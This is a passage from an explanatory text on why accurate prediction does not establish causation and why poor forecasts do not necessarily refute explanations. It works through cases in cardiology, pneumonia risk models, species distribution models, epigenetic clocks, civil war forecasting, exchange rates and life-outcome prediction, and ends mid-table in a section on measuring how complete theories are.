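Voight and colleagues looked for people whose HDL was higher for a reason that affected nothing else. They used Mendelian randomisation, which treats inheritance as a natural experiment. A child receives one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so a variant that raises HDL works rather like the random tutoring voucher described earlier. The method requires that the variant affect heart attacks only through HDL.

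About 2.6 per cent of people carry a variant of the gene LIPG that raises HDL by 0.14 mmol/L, or 0.29 standard deviations, and leaves LDL, blood pressure and other known risk factors about the same. In observational data, each standard deviation increase in HDL is associated with an odds ratio of 0.62 for a heart attack. If HDL protects as much as this suggests, carriers should have 13 per cent lower odds of a heart attack (0.62^0.29 = 0.87). Voight and colleagues compared 20,913 people who had had a heart attack with 95,407 who had not, and found an odds ratio for carriers of 0.99 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11).

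They then combined 14 common variants associated only with HDL into a score, and did the same with 13 variants associated only with LDL. The figures are odds ratios for one standard deviation more of each kind of cholesterol:

| | Observational data | Genetic score |
|---|---|---|
| HDL | 0.62 (0.58 to 0.66) | 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26) |
| LDL | 1.54 (1.45 to 1.63) | 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69) |

The LDL result makes the HDL result much more convincing. The same method detected a cause that drug trials had already confirmed, so its failure to find an effect of HDL is less likely to be a fault of the method. But the interval for HDL is wide, so although it excludes an effect as large as the observational data suggest, it does not rule out a smaller one.

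Evidence from a second gene supports the same conclusion. *HDL in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* describes Danish studies of people with mutations in the gene ABCA1, whose HDL is 17 mg/dL lower throughout their lives. In one of the cohorts, HDL lower by that amount was associated with a 70 per cent higher risk of heart disease. But carriers had an odds ratio for heart disease of 0.93, and even the upper end of the confidence interval, 1.62, was below the 1.70 that the association implied.

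Some genetic evidence supports the idea that HDL protects against heart disease. *HDL Is Not Dead Yet* points out that two common variants that reduce CETP activity raise HDL and are associated with less heart disease. But the CETP variant that Voight and colleagues tested also lowers LDL slightly, which may explain the lower risk. Similarly, six of the 15 variants linked to higher HDL in their data were associated with fewer heart attacks, and all six also affected LDL or triglycerides, another blood fat.

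Burgess, Freitag and colleagues (2014), in *Using Multivariable Mendelian Randomization to Disentangle the Causal Effects of Lipid Fractions*, tried to separate the effects of the three fats by estimating them together, as in a regression with several predictors. They started with 185 variants, excluded those that also affected blood pressure or body mass index, and concluded that HDL may protect against heart disease after all. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that the remaining 162 variants affect heart disease only through the three fats, which is harder to check for 162 variants than for one.

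Trials of later drugs did not restore support for the claim. *CANHEART* reports that other CETP inhibitors and extended-release niacin, which also raises HDL, failed to improve patients' outcomes in several large trials. Another CETP inhibitor, anacetrapib, reduced major coronary events by 9 per cent in a trial published in 2017, but it also lowered LDL, which could account for the benefit.

Some researchers now suspect that HDL cholesterol is a poor measure of whatever it is about HDL that affects cardiovascular risk. *Quo Vadis after AEGIS*, a 2025 review, describes two genetic studies of HDL particles. Both linked larger particles to a higher risk of cardiovascular disease and found signs that medium-sized ones protect against it. If this is right, drugs that raise total HDL cholesterol could increase the larger particles rather than the protective ones.

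Doctors still use HDL to predict cardiovascular risk, but the treatment targets are LDL and non-HDL cholesterol, which is all cholesterol except HDL. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) recommends using the PREVENT risk equations, which include HDL, when deciding whom to treat. For people with a ten-year risk of at least 10 per cent, the American College of Cardiology's *Lower Sooner* (2026) gives goals of below 70 mg/dL for LDL and below 100 mg/dL for non-HDL cholesterol.

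### Asthma and deaths from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One system that learned readable rules produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), explain that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

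A made-up example shows why the rule was dangerous. Suppose that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die when treated in intensive care, 20 per cent would die if sent home, and 11 per cent of patients without asthma die. A model's forecast of a 5 per cent risk for the next asthmatic patient is correct if that patient receives the usual intensive care. If a hospital instead sends that patient home because the forecast risk is low, the risk rises to 20 per cent.

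The rule may even describe a causal effect correctly. If asthma gets people into intensive care and intensive care saves them, asthma could lower the total risk of dying from pneumonia under the hospitals' usual practice. Intensive care would then be a mediator, and the hospital's decision would remove it.

Caruana and colleagues fitted newer models to records of 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86 per cent had died. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Logistic regression scored 0.843, a random forest 0.846, and their own method 0.857. Their method adds up a separate curve for each variable and a few for pairs of variables, so doctors can see how each variable or pair changes the predicted risk.

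This model was the most accurate, and it too predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted a lower risk when nobody had measured a patient's blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble, presumably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look well. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, get earlier or more intensive care, and wanted this investigated before anyone used those parts of the model.

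Because the curves are separate, an expert can delete the one for asthma or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The edited model would probably score worse in cross-validation, since the patients in every test group had also received the usual care. The 1990s researchers had decided against using neural networks on patients because they knew how to correct the asthma problem but had no way to see what similar patterns the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also have done well because doctors treated them aggressively.

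Caruana and colleagues give the intensive-care explanation without testing it, and they note that randomizing patients' care to get better data would usually be unethical. The explanation rests on medical knowledge of asthma and how hospitals treat it. That knowledge is ample reason not to send asthmatic patients home, but it doesn't show how much of the difference in deaths was due to intensive care and how much to other causes, such as asthmatic patients seeking help sooner.

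### Species maps made from paintings

Ecologists often want to know why a species lives where it does. A species distribution model uses records of where people have found the species, along with variables such as temperature, rainfall and altitude, to estimate how suitable other places are. Even when the model predicts held-out records well, its variables may not determine where the species can live.

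Fourcade and colleagues (2018), in *Paintings predict the distribution of species*, tested that inference with predictors that could not be causes. They laid 20 paintings over a map of Europe and the surrounding region and recorded the colours at each place as if they were climate data. They then modelled the distributions of 509 European species twice, once from the paintings and once from 20 real climate and terrain variables. *A modern method of multiple working hypotheses to improve inference in ecology* (Yanco, McDevitt and colleagues, 2020) reproduces two of the paintings, a portrait by John Singer Sargent and a landscape by Zhang Daqian.

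Most of the models based on paintings were good by the usual standards. Some, including one for the land snail *Candidula unifasciata*, scored higher than the models based on real variables.

Paintings laid over a map can predict where a species lives because the colours and the species' distribution both vary smoothly across it. Suppose that a snail lives only in the Alps, and that a red sleeve in one painting covers them. A model will learn to associate red with the snail. With 20 paintings, the combination of colours identifies a location almost as well as a postcode does. If the ecologist picks the test records at random, they will also come from the Alps, often from within a few kilometres of a record used to fit the model, so the model will predict them correctly.

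The model will fail when it predicts a distant region where red is unrelated to the records. Fourcade and colleagues found that the real and painted models were easier to tell apart when the test records were far from the fitting records. They recommend judging models only by how well they transfer to distant areas, and interpreting even those scores with great caution. *Assessing geographic and climatic variables to predict the potential distribution*, a study of the sandfly that spreads leishmaniasis in Brazil, uses this kind of test, dividing the records into four blocks by latitude and longitude and predicting each block from the others.

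Irrelevant variables, such as the paintings, often predict randomly chosen test records well, so a good score on such records is weak evidence for any particular cause. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. This doesn't show that climate is irrelevant to snails.

Yanco and colleagues suggest that ecologists may also be leaving out causes unrelated to habitat. They simulated animals that prefer one type of habitat and animals that settle near one another. The two groups often used the habitats in similar proportions. A more detailed measure of how tightly the animals clustered could sometimes distinguish the two explanations. An experiment with decoys could also do so, because decoys should attract animals only if they are drawn to one another.

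### Clocks that read age from DNA

Cells attach chemical tags called methyl groups to their DNA, and the pattern of tags changes as people get older. In 2013 the geneticist Steve Horvath used a relative of the lasso to choose 353 sites on the DNA and combine them into a formula for a person's age. Its median error in new samples was 3.6 years, and it worked for many tissues. Such formulas are called epigenetic clocks. Later studies found that people tend to die sooner if their epigenetic clock gives an age above their real one.

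The causal claim is that the tags at these sites drive ageing, so that resetting them would keep people healthy for longer. A clock's accuracy can't support this claim, because changing the tags doesn't change how long ago someone was born. The clock predicts age from the effects of ageing, much as a doctor diagnoses measles from the spots. Greater accuracy can also make a clock less useful for identifying who is ageing fast, since a perfect clock would give everyone their exact age. In 2019 Qian Zhang and colleagues found that as clocks estimated age more accurately, their errors became less informative about who would die.

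In 2024 Kejun Ying and colleagues used Mendelian randomisation to look for the causal sites. They identified genetic variants that change the tags at a particular site and tested whether those variants also affect lifespan and other ageing-related traits. Existing clocks contained no more of the apparently causal sites than expected by chance. Ying and colleagues built two new clocks from these sites, one for changes that seem harmful and one for changes that seem protective. The distinction matters for treatment because a drug that reversed every change might also undo the body's defences against damage.

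These results have the same weakness as the genetic evidence on HDL. A variant near a gene may change the tags and also affect health by some other route, so the sites are only candidates for further tests. Editing the tags directly is a stronger test. In 2025 Wolfgang Wagner's group reported that editing individual age-related sites in human cells also changed many other sites that vary with age. Researchers can therefore change a clock's estimate of age, but the experiment did not show whether doing so slows ageing.

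### Decisions that need only a forecast

A defender of prediction can reply that many decisions don't depend on causes. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two decisions about rain. Someone facing a drought who must decide whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella needs to know only the chance of rain.

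Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of changing the decision has two parts:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀)

The first part is the direct benefit of the decision, such as staying dry under an umbrella. Its size depends on Y, so the decision-maker has to forecast Y. The second part is the benefit from changing Y, and calculating it requires an estimate of the decision's effect on Y. An umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so its second part is zero. A rain dance is useful only if it brings rain, so its first part is zero.

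Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans. The operation costs about $15,000 and takes months to recover from, so it is futile for someone who will die soon afterwards. They used 3,305 variables from insurance claims to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself may cause those. In the period they studied, 4.2 per cent of all patients died, compared with 24.2 per cent of the tenth with the highest predicted risk.

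They estimated that giving those operations to eligible patients at ordinary risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. People can debate whether that is a good trade, but the debate doesn't depend on which variables cause death.

Each of the four predictors is useful for some decisions and misleading for others:

| Predictor | A forecast is enough for | A causal estimate is needed for |
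|---|---|---|
| HDL cholesterol | Estimating a patient's risk of heart disease | Deciding whether to raise HDL |
| Asthma in pneumonia patients | Estimating how many patients will die under usual care | Deciding whom to send home |
| Colours of paintings | Guessing where else in a surveyed region a species lives | Predicting where it will live in a warmer climate |
| Epigenetic clocks | Estimating the age of an unidentified person | Deciding whether to alter methylation |

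A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs a causal estimate of how much statins reduce the risk of a heart attack, which trials provide. The doctor also needs to predict the patient's risk without treatment, because a drug that prevents a quarter of heart attacks does more good for someone at 20 per cent risk than for someone at 2 per cent. Measuring HDL cholesterol can improve that prediction whether or not HDL protects against heart attacks.

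In the pneumonia project, the hospital wanted to know a patient's risk before deciding on admission. Admission changes that risk, and by different amounts for different patients, so this was not the umbrella problem it appeared to be. The same difficulty exists wherever forecasts guide treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy only to patients with a good forecast. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would help.

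Suppose, hypothetically, that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 per cent of the slow-growing group and 50 per cent of the fast-growing group survive for six months. Under the new policy, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 30 per cent, which lowers overall survival from 60 to 50 per cent. The model's AUC nevertheless rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because survival now differs more between the two groups, so anyone who judged the policy by the model's accuracy would call it a success.

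van Amsterdam and colleagues also consider calibration, which means that, for example, 20 per cent of the patients given a 20 per cent risk have the outcome. In their simplified setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it has changed nobody's outcome, so it is useless for choosing treatments. Jessica (2025), in *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems*, quotes a similar argument from a group of researchers about automated decisions in general: once an organisation uses a predictive system, the system acts as a change of policy.

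### How the deciding tests worked

Each useful test in these cases created a situation in which a cause and a mere marker should lead to different results. More accurate forecasts for the same kind of patients or places would not have settled the question. The torcetrapib trial intervened on HDL, although the drug also changed other things. Inherited variants provided a natural experiment with fewer effects besides the change in HDL, and the paintings provided a comparison with predictors known to be irrelevant.

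Two of these studies also checked the test they used. Voight and colleagues applied their method to LDL, a known cause, and it passed, so HDL's failure is evidence that HDL is not a cause. Fourcade and colleagues applied the ecologists' usual test to paintings, which are not causes, and most of them passed too, so passing it is weak evidence that climate is a cause. A researcher who wants to treat a good predictor as a cause can often run both checks before a trial starts.

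## What poor prediction shows about an explanation

Researchers often assume that a cause must be an accurate predictor, even when they accept that an accurate predictor may not be a cause. Vision of Humanity's *Predicting civil conflict* describes a project that relied on this assumption. Its researchers trained algorithms to forecast civil conflict and measured each variable's importance by how much the error rose when they removed it. They argued that a variable must be able to predict conflict to be a cause of it, so poor predictors have no place in a causal model.

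The made-up school of 100 pupils shows why this rule is unsafe. If ten hours of tutoring raised every score by 12 points instead of 5, pupils with and without tutoring would both average 66, because more of the tutored pupils started the year weak. Hours of tutoring alone would not help predict scores, despite having a large effect on them. Adding pupils' starting level to the model would reveal the effect. But adding a mediator can make a real cause look useless for prediction, as adding fungus does to the antifungal treatment in McElreath's plant example.

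A more moderate view is that bad forecasts are evidence, but not proof, of a bad explanation. Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), a post by a team that forecast political crises for the US government, argues that researchers understand less when they pretend their explanations don't have to predict accurately. But if a correct explanation would have forecast just as badly in the same circumstances, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the bad forecasts are not evidence against the explanation.

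### A small effect that is worth having

Suppose a treatment given to half of the 1,000 pupils in a trial raises their exam scores by 0.2 standard deviations. The treated pupils then average 0.1 standard deviations above the overall mean and the others 0.1 below it. The difference between the groups contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the variance of the scores, or about 1 per cent of the total. Knowing who had the treatment would reduce the typical error in forecasting a pupil's score by only half a per cent.

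The treatment may still be well worth having. If 30 per cent of untreated pupils fail the exam and scores follow a normal distribution, about 23.5 per cent of treated pupils will fail. In a country with 100,000 pupils a year, treating everyone would mean about 6,500 fewer failures. A government can't judge from R² whether that justifies the cost.

A trial of 1,000 pupils would detect this effect nearly nine times in ten, but a trial of 100 would detect it less than one time in five. Wu and colleagues' inequality implies that a forecaster with data from fewer than 100 pupils would predict better, on average, by ignoring the treatment.

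Someone who rejects an explanation because it forecasts badly assumes that chance plays a small enough part for anyone to forecast the outcome well, that the forecaster has data on the causes that matter, and that the sample is large enough to estimate their effects. They also assume that the explanation is about individual cases, not averages or differences between groups.

### Civil wars

In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) compared the statistical significance of each variable with its predictive power in two of the most influential statistical models of civil war, one by Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler and the other by James Fearon and David Laitin. Ward et al. concluded that research on conflict had produced many statistically significant results but little accurate guidance about where war would break out, and that relying on significance could distort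 people's view of which causes matter most.

Ward, Metternich and colleagues later put the Fearon–Laitin model to a harder test in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (2013). The model's variables include income per head, population, mountainous terrain, oil exports and ethnic divisions. Ward and his colleagues used it to calculate each country's risk of civil war in 1999, the last year of the original data, and used those risks to forecast the next ten years. In the 1,310 country-years they examined, 40 new wars began.

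| Forecast a war if its probability is at least | Wars correctly forecast, out of 40 | False alarms, out of 1,270 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 245 |
| 0.05 | 24 | 495 |

Both of the wars forecast at the highest threshold were in Nigeria, in 2004 and 2009. At a threshold of 0.1, about 94 per cent of the forecast wars did not happen.

Part of this failure comes from the way the test turned one year's risk into ten years of forecasts. For a country that stayed at peace, the formula was

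probability in year N = 1 − (1 − risk in 1999)^(N − 1999)

This is the probability that a war will have started since 1999, but Ward and colleagues scored it as a forecast for year N alone. The probabilities for all countries added up to 1.86 wars in 2000, when the two probabilities are the same, and to 13.1 in 2009. Three wars began in each of those years.

Even with the right formula, a count of correct forecasts can make a good model look useless, because civil wars are rare. In a hypothetical world of 160 countries, suppose 20 have a 10 per cent risk of civil war each year and the other 140 have a 1 per cent risk. About 34 wars would start over ten years. A model that gives every country the right risk would forecast none of them if it predicts war only where the risk is above 50 per cent. With a threshold of 5 per cent, it would correctly forecast about 20, with about 180 false alarms.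 Yet the model identifies the countries where war is ten times as likely, and if nothing else distinguishes the countries, no model could do better.

The AUC of this imaginary model is 0.74. Kindel (2016), in *Prediction and cross validation*, cross-validated the two real models and found an AUC of 0.74 for Fearon and Laitin's and 0.81 for Collier and Hoeffler's. These figures may be too high, because random splits of the data put different years of the same country in both the fitting and the test groups. For 2000 to 2009, Ward and colleagues found an AUC of only 0.65 for the Fearon–Laitin model, although their formula may have lowered it. These results show that a model that forecasts 2 wars out of 40 can still rank countries' risks fairly well, but not that its causes are right. In *Can We Predict Civil War?*, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) looks back at its own forecasts and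 likewise concludes that it was possible to predict civil wars in 2009.

The model is also better suited to explaining where wars happen than when. Fearon and Laitin (2005), in *Civil War Narratives*, write that they mainly wanted to know what distinguishes countries that have had civil wars from those that have not. Mountains may be part of the answer, but as Predictive Heuristics points out, the mountainous share of a country's territory hardly changes over short periods, so it can't indicate the year a war will start.

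Ward and colleagues accept that the poor forecasts are "not an indictment" of Fearon and Laitin's work. They object to using a significant coefficient for oil exports to explain why war broke out in one country and not another. They also describe how Fearon and Laitin examined Burkina Faso, where the model's prediction was wrong. Fearon and Laitin found their proposed mechanisms at work there, although the conflict had not escalated, and took this as support for their theory. Ward and colleagues reply that political scientists have put too little effort into explaining how discontent turns into war. Both may be right, since a real mechanism can be only part of the explanation.

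Ward and colleagues' own model forecasts conflict month by month from news reports of protests, threats and fighting. On held-back data, it correctly identified 199 of 286 cases of conflict, with 33 false alarms among the 1,781 cases without conflict. But only four of these conflicts began during the test period, so nearly all the successes were conflicts already under way. Last month's fighting predicts this month's very well, but it doesn't explain why the fighting started. For the months in which the four new conflicts began, the model gave Senegal a 26 per cent chance of conflict, Nigeria 11 per cent, and Syria and Libya less than 0.05 per cent each.

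Researchers disagree about whether theory improves forecasts of civil war. In *Forecasting Civil Wars*, Blair and Sambanis reported that a small model based on theories of escalation did better than models not based on theory. Ward and other critics replied in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict* that this result depended on smoothing the curves used to calculate accuracy. When they removed the smoothing and corrected other mistakes, several of the rival models did better than the escalation model. If a choice of smoothing can reverse a ranking, the ranking is weak evidence about which explanation is right.

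Critics also care about prediction because governments use these models for advice. Gleditsch (2022), in *One without the Other?*, argues that policy advice is a prediction because it makes claims about future consequences. But an adviser who says that higher incomes will reduce the risk of war is predicting the result of an intervention, which ordinary forecasts of war don't test directly. Radean and Beger (2025), in *Not so average after all*, add that analysts often apply an average effect to a single country. In the imaginary world above, a policy that halved every country's risk would lower it by 5 percentage points in the dangerous countries and by half a point in the others, so the average reduction would match neither group.

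### Exchange rates

In 1983 the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested several theories that explain the exchange rate between two currencies by economic fundamentals, such as the countries' money supplies, output and interest rates. Using data from the 1970s, they found that forecasting no change in the rate was generally more accurate than using the theories, as Engel and West (2004) summarise in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*. We would expect this if exchange rates follow a random walk, in which every change is unpredictable. Later studies reported some successes, especially at longer horizons, but no model has consistently done well across currencies and periods.

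Engel and West answered that the theories themselves imply something close to a random walk. In a simple version, the exchange rate s depends on a fundamental m, such as the difference between two countries' money supplies, and on the rate people expect next quarter:

s now = (1 − b) × m now + b × expected s next quarter

The discount factor b, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight of the expected future rate. Suppose that each quarter's change in m equals φ times the previous change plus some unpredictable news. Solving the equation then gives

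change in s = [φ(1 − b) / (1 − bφ)] × last change in m + [1 / (1 − bφ)] × news

Only the first term is predictable, and it shrinks towards zero as b approaches 1. People expect m to keep growing, so today's exchange rate already reflects most of that growth, and news causes most of next quarter's change in the rate.

If φ is 0.5, someone who knew this equation exactly could predict 7.7 per cent of the variation in exchange-rate changes when b is 0.5, but only 0.3 per cent when b is 0.9. Engel and West calculate that researchers would need about 55 quarters of data to detect a relation between successive changes in the first case, and about 1,600 quarters, or 400 years, in the second. They report that b is quite close to 1 in reasonable versions of some exchange-rate models.

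If Engel and West are right, economists should have expected the theories to forecast badly even if they were true, so the bad forecasts are little evidence against the theories. By the same reasoning, the random walk is little evidence for them, so Engel and West tested another prediction of the theories. If exchange rates reflect what people expect to happen to fundamentals, current rates should help to forecast future fundamentals. They examined the dollar's rate against the currencies of the six other G7 countries from 1974 to 2001 and found some evidence of such a link, especially for variables measured in money terms. The link was modest, but much stronger than any link from current fundamentals to future exchange rates.

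Engel and West acknowledge a rival explanation, that unmeasured shocks dominate exchange rates and follow a random walk. They generally could not find a stable long-run relationship between exchange rates and the fundamentals they measured, which supports this explanation.

In the 1983 test, Meese and Rogoff used the actual future values of the fundamentals, and the models still failed to beat a random walk. With the simple equation above, anyone who knew next quarter's m could work out the news and forecast the rate perfectly, so near-random movement can't fully explain the failure. The models must also have had wrong coefficients or lacked important causes, such as news about later years or the unmeasured shocks.

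Economists have since disagreed about how far Engel and West's result extends. Nason and Rogers (2008), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, show that it holds in a larger class of models. A 2021 paper with the same main title objects that in a complete model of two economies, a discount factor of 1 also implies that people in the two countries fully insure one another against falls in consumption, which they do not.

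### Children's lives

Sociologists have many theories about why some children do better than others, and the Fragile Families Challenge tested how well anyone could predict these differences. Its data came from a study that has followed thousands of families in 20 large American cities since their children were born, around 2000. Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams the data collected up to age 9 and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. *Modeling Social Systems* (Aldana, Barak Ventura and colleagues, 2025) reports that the teams used very different methods, made surprisingly similar predictions and only narrowly beat a simple baseline model.

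The best R² on new cases was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether a child's main carer had been laid off. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because some outcomes were much rarer than others. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that 21 per cent of carers had been laid off, but only 6 per cent of families had been evicted. Suppose a fifth of families had a 20 per cent risk of eviction, the rest had a 2.5 per cent risk, and a model predicted every family's risk correctly. Its R² would be only 0.09, although one group's risk is eight times the other's.

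Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, investigated why the forecasts of grades were so poor. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is how much outcomes vary among people who gave the same answers to every question in the data. Learning error is how far a model's prediction is from the true average for those people, and it includes bias and variance. A better method or a larger sample can reduce only the learning error. Researchers would have to ask different questions or predict over a shorter period to reduce the irreducible error.

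Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose children had done much better or worse than the most accurate model predicted. A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood, but after the age of 9 her father died, her mother became depressed and Bella began to struggle at school. For a boy they call Charles, the model predicted grades of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75. He was attending online school that term from the basement, where he played video games, and his grades recovered once his mother made him work upstairs. In both cases the apparent cause arose after the last data the teams could use were collected.

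Other causes existed by the age of 9, but the survey had missed them or measured them crudely. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning and her grandparents provided an address near a better school. Hennessey had said at age 9 that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In the interview, she described physical fights and not getting her mother's attention when she needed it. The model could not distinguish her from children who were merely distant from their mothers.

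Asking about every such circumstance would add variables, which may reduce the irreducible error but make learning harder. The teams already had 12,942 variables for each child, but only 2,121 children whose grades they could use to fit their models. Even if every variable were a yes-or-no answer, there would be far more possible combinations of answers than people who have ever lived.

The interviews can't show how much of the error came from each source, because only 40 families were interviewed and they were explaining events in hindsight. The 160 teams got similar results, which suggests that a more sophisticated method would not have helped much. But all the teams used the same small sample, so they may have shared a large learning error too.

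The interviews show why the Challenge is a poor test of many explanations. Bella's story suggests that losing a parent can damage a child's schoolwork. Researchers would test that idea by comparing children who lost a parent with similar children who did not. A forecast made before the father's death leaves out the supposed cause, so its failure is not evidence against that idea.

### Births and the limits set by chance

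A Dutch project tried to remove several of these excuses. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, report a competition in which 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. They could use a detailed survey, and some of them could also use government registers covering the whole population. The organisers scored forecasts by

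F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of forecast births that happened, and recall is the share of people who had a child whom the model identified.

| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People used to fit the model | 987 | About 4 million |
| Precision of the best model | 91% | 55% |
| Recall of the best model | 66% | 64% |
| F1 of the best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
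| Estimated highest possible F1 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises the survey model's F1, but that model also did better than the register model when Sivak and colleagues tested both on the same people. The register model improved very little beyond about 100,000 training people, so a small sample was not the main problem. Teams entered a transformer and a fine-tuned large language model in 2024, but both did slightly worse than an established method based on decision trees. Combining the best models didn't help.

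The last row of the table is an estimate of how far chance limits the forecasts. Sivak and colleagues simulated people whose chances of having a child depended only on age, whether they had a partner and whether they intended to have a child. The month in which a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy ended in a birth and whether contraception failed were random. They then fitted a model that used all three characteristics as predictors, and its F1 score is the estimated limit. The limit is lower if contraceptive failure accounts for 17 per cent of births, the share that are unplanned, than if it accounts for 1 per cent.

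Chance in conception and pregnancy therefore explains part of the shortfall from a perfect score, but not all of it. The limit is uncertain. A fertility test might predict some of what the simulation treats as luck, which would raise the limit. But the simulated people never changed their minds or put off trying for a child, and Sivak and colleagues think the true limit is more likely to be lower than their estimate.

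The simpler models in the competition show how little a forecast can reveal about causes. A regression on age, sex, education, partnership and existing children had an F1 of only 0.25 in the survey, even though age clearly affects whether people can have children. A regression on people's stated intentions alone scored 0.64, and only 38 per cent of the survey models beat it. Intentions are a much better predictor, but they don't explain why some people want a child and others don't.

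### Which claims a failed forecast damages

Astronomers have faced the same difficulty in deciding what a failed prediction counts against, because the fault can lie in the theory, an unknown planet or a wrong measurement. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this, and observers found Neptune close to that position in 1846. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain a drift in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist. The fault was in Newton's law of gravity, and general relativity accounted for the drift in 1915. Remaining deviations in the orbit of Uranus prompted the search that found Pluto in 1930. Douglas uses Pluto as an example of a discovery that came from a failed prediction, but Pluto proved far too light to have caused the deviations. In 1993 the astronomer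 Myles Standish showed that the deviations disappeared when he used a better figure for Neptune's mass, from the Voyager 2 spacecraft.

In the social sciences, poor forecasts count most against the claim that a cause is important, in the sense of accounting for much of the difference between individuals. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (Breen and Seltzer, 2026) linked the 1940 American census to death records for about 121,000 men born in 1910. Men with college degrees lived nearly three years longer on average than men with only elementary schooling. But the best combination of algorithms, using education, income, race, occupation, marital status and other census records, accounted for only 1.3 per cent of the variation in age at death among men not used to fit it. Unless something unrecorded offsets its effect, schooling cannot be a major reason why one of these men died at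 68 and another at 90. This result does not cast doubt on the three-year gap between the groups, though neither figure shows how much of that gap schooling caused.

Poor forecasts also weaken the claim that a theory includes all the main causes, but only if we know how accurate the forecasts could have been. The best models of births fall short of the estimated limit on accuracy, so they are probably missing something other than luck in conception. The best forecast of grades left 81 per cent of the variation unexplained, and nobody knows how much of that was chance.

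Forecasting worse than a rival counts against a theory only if the theory implies that it should have done better. Economists could not claim that their exchange-rate models forecast better than the assumption that rates would stay the same. But that assumption names no causes, so its success did not support another explanation of exchange rates. Likewise, a theory's predictive benchmark is the accuracy of the best available predictive model, and that model need not be a better explanation.

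An estimate of an average effect can be credible despite bad forecasts of individual cases if other evidence supports it, such as the randomised trials of tutoring. No such trials support the estimated effect of oil exports on civil war. Bad forecasts don't refute that estimate either, but without good forecasts, the main evidence for it is a statistically significant coefficient in observational data, which a confounder could also have produced.

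## Using accurate predictive models to judge theories of mind and behaviour

A theory may forecast badly because it is missing something or because the outcome depends largely on chance. Shmueli proposed using predictive models to tell which. These models don't have to represent causes, so the best of them tend to be more accurate than explanatory models. Their accuracy therefore gives some idea of how predictable an outcome is. If a theory is much less accurate than the best predictive model, researchers can probably gain a lot by improving it. If it is almost as accurate, Shmueli suggests, they may be able to add only a little to their understanding. If even the best predictive model does badly, as with the life outcomes of American children, researchers may need new measurements.

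Experiments on judgement and choice suit this proposal well because a psychologist can put the same question to hundreds of people and see how much their answers vary.

### How complete a theory is

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turned the idea into a number:

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the theory) / (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error)

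A theory scores 0 if it predicts no better than the naive rule, and 1 if no other rule with the same information could predict better.

Their main example uses 50 lotteries, each with two possible outcomes. In an earlier experiment, 179 students in Zurich had stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each lottery, which gave 8,906 answers. The naive rule predicts that people value a lottery at its average payout, so they would value an even chance of 40 francs or nothing at 20 francs.

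Cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, allows people to misjudge both money and probabilities. For a lottery that pays z₁ with probability p and otherwise a smaller prize z₂, its prediction is

w(p) × z₁^α + (1 − w(p)) × z₂^α, where w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The researcher estimates α, γ and δ from the data. With this experiment's estimates, a 10 per cent chance of the larger prize counts as about 14 per cent, an even chance as 33 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as 61 per cent. The theory therefore predicts that people will value an even chance of 40 francs at 14 to 15 francs.

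| Rule | Average squared error | Completeness |
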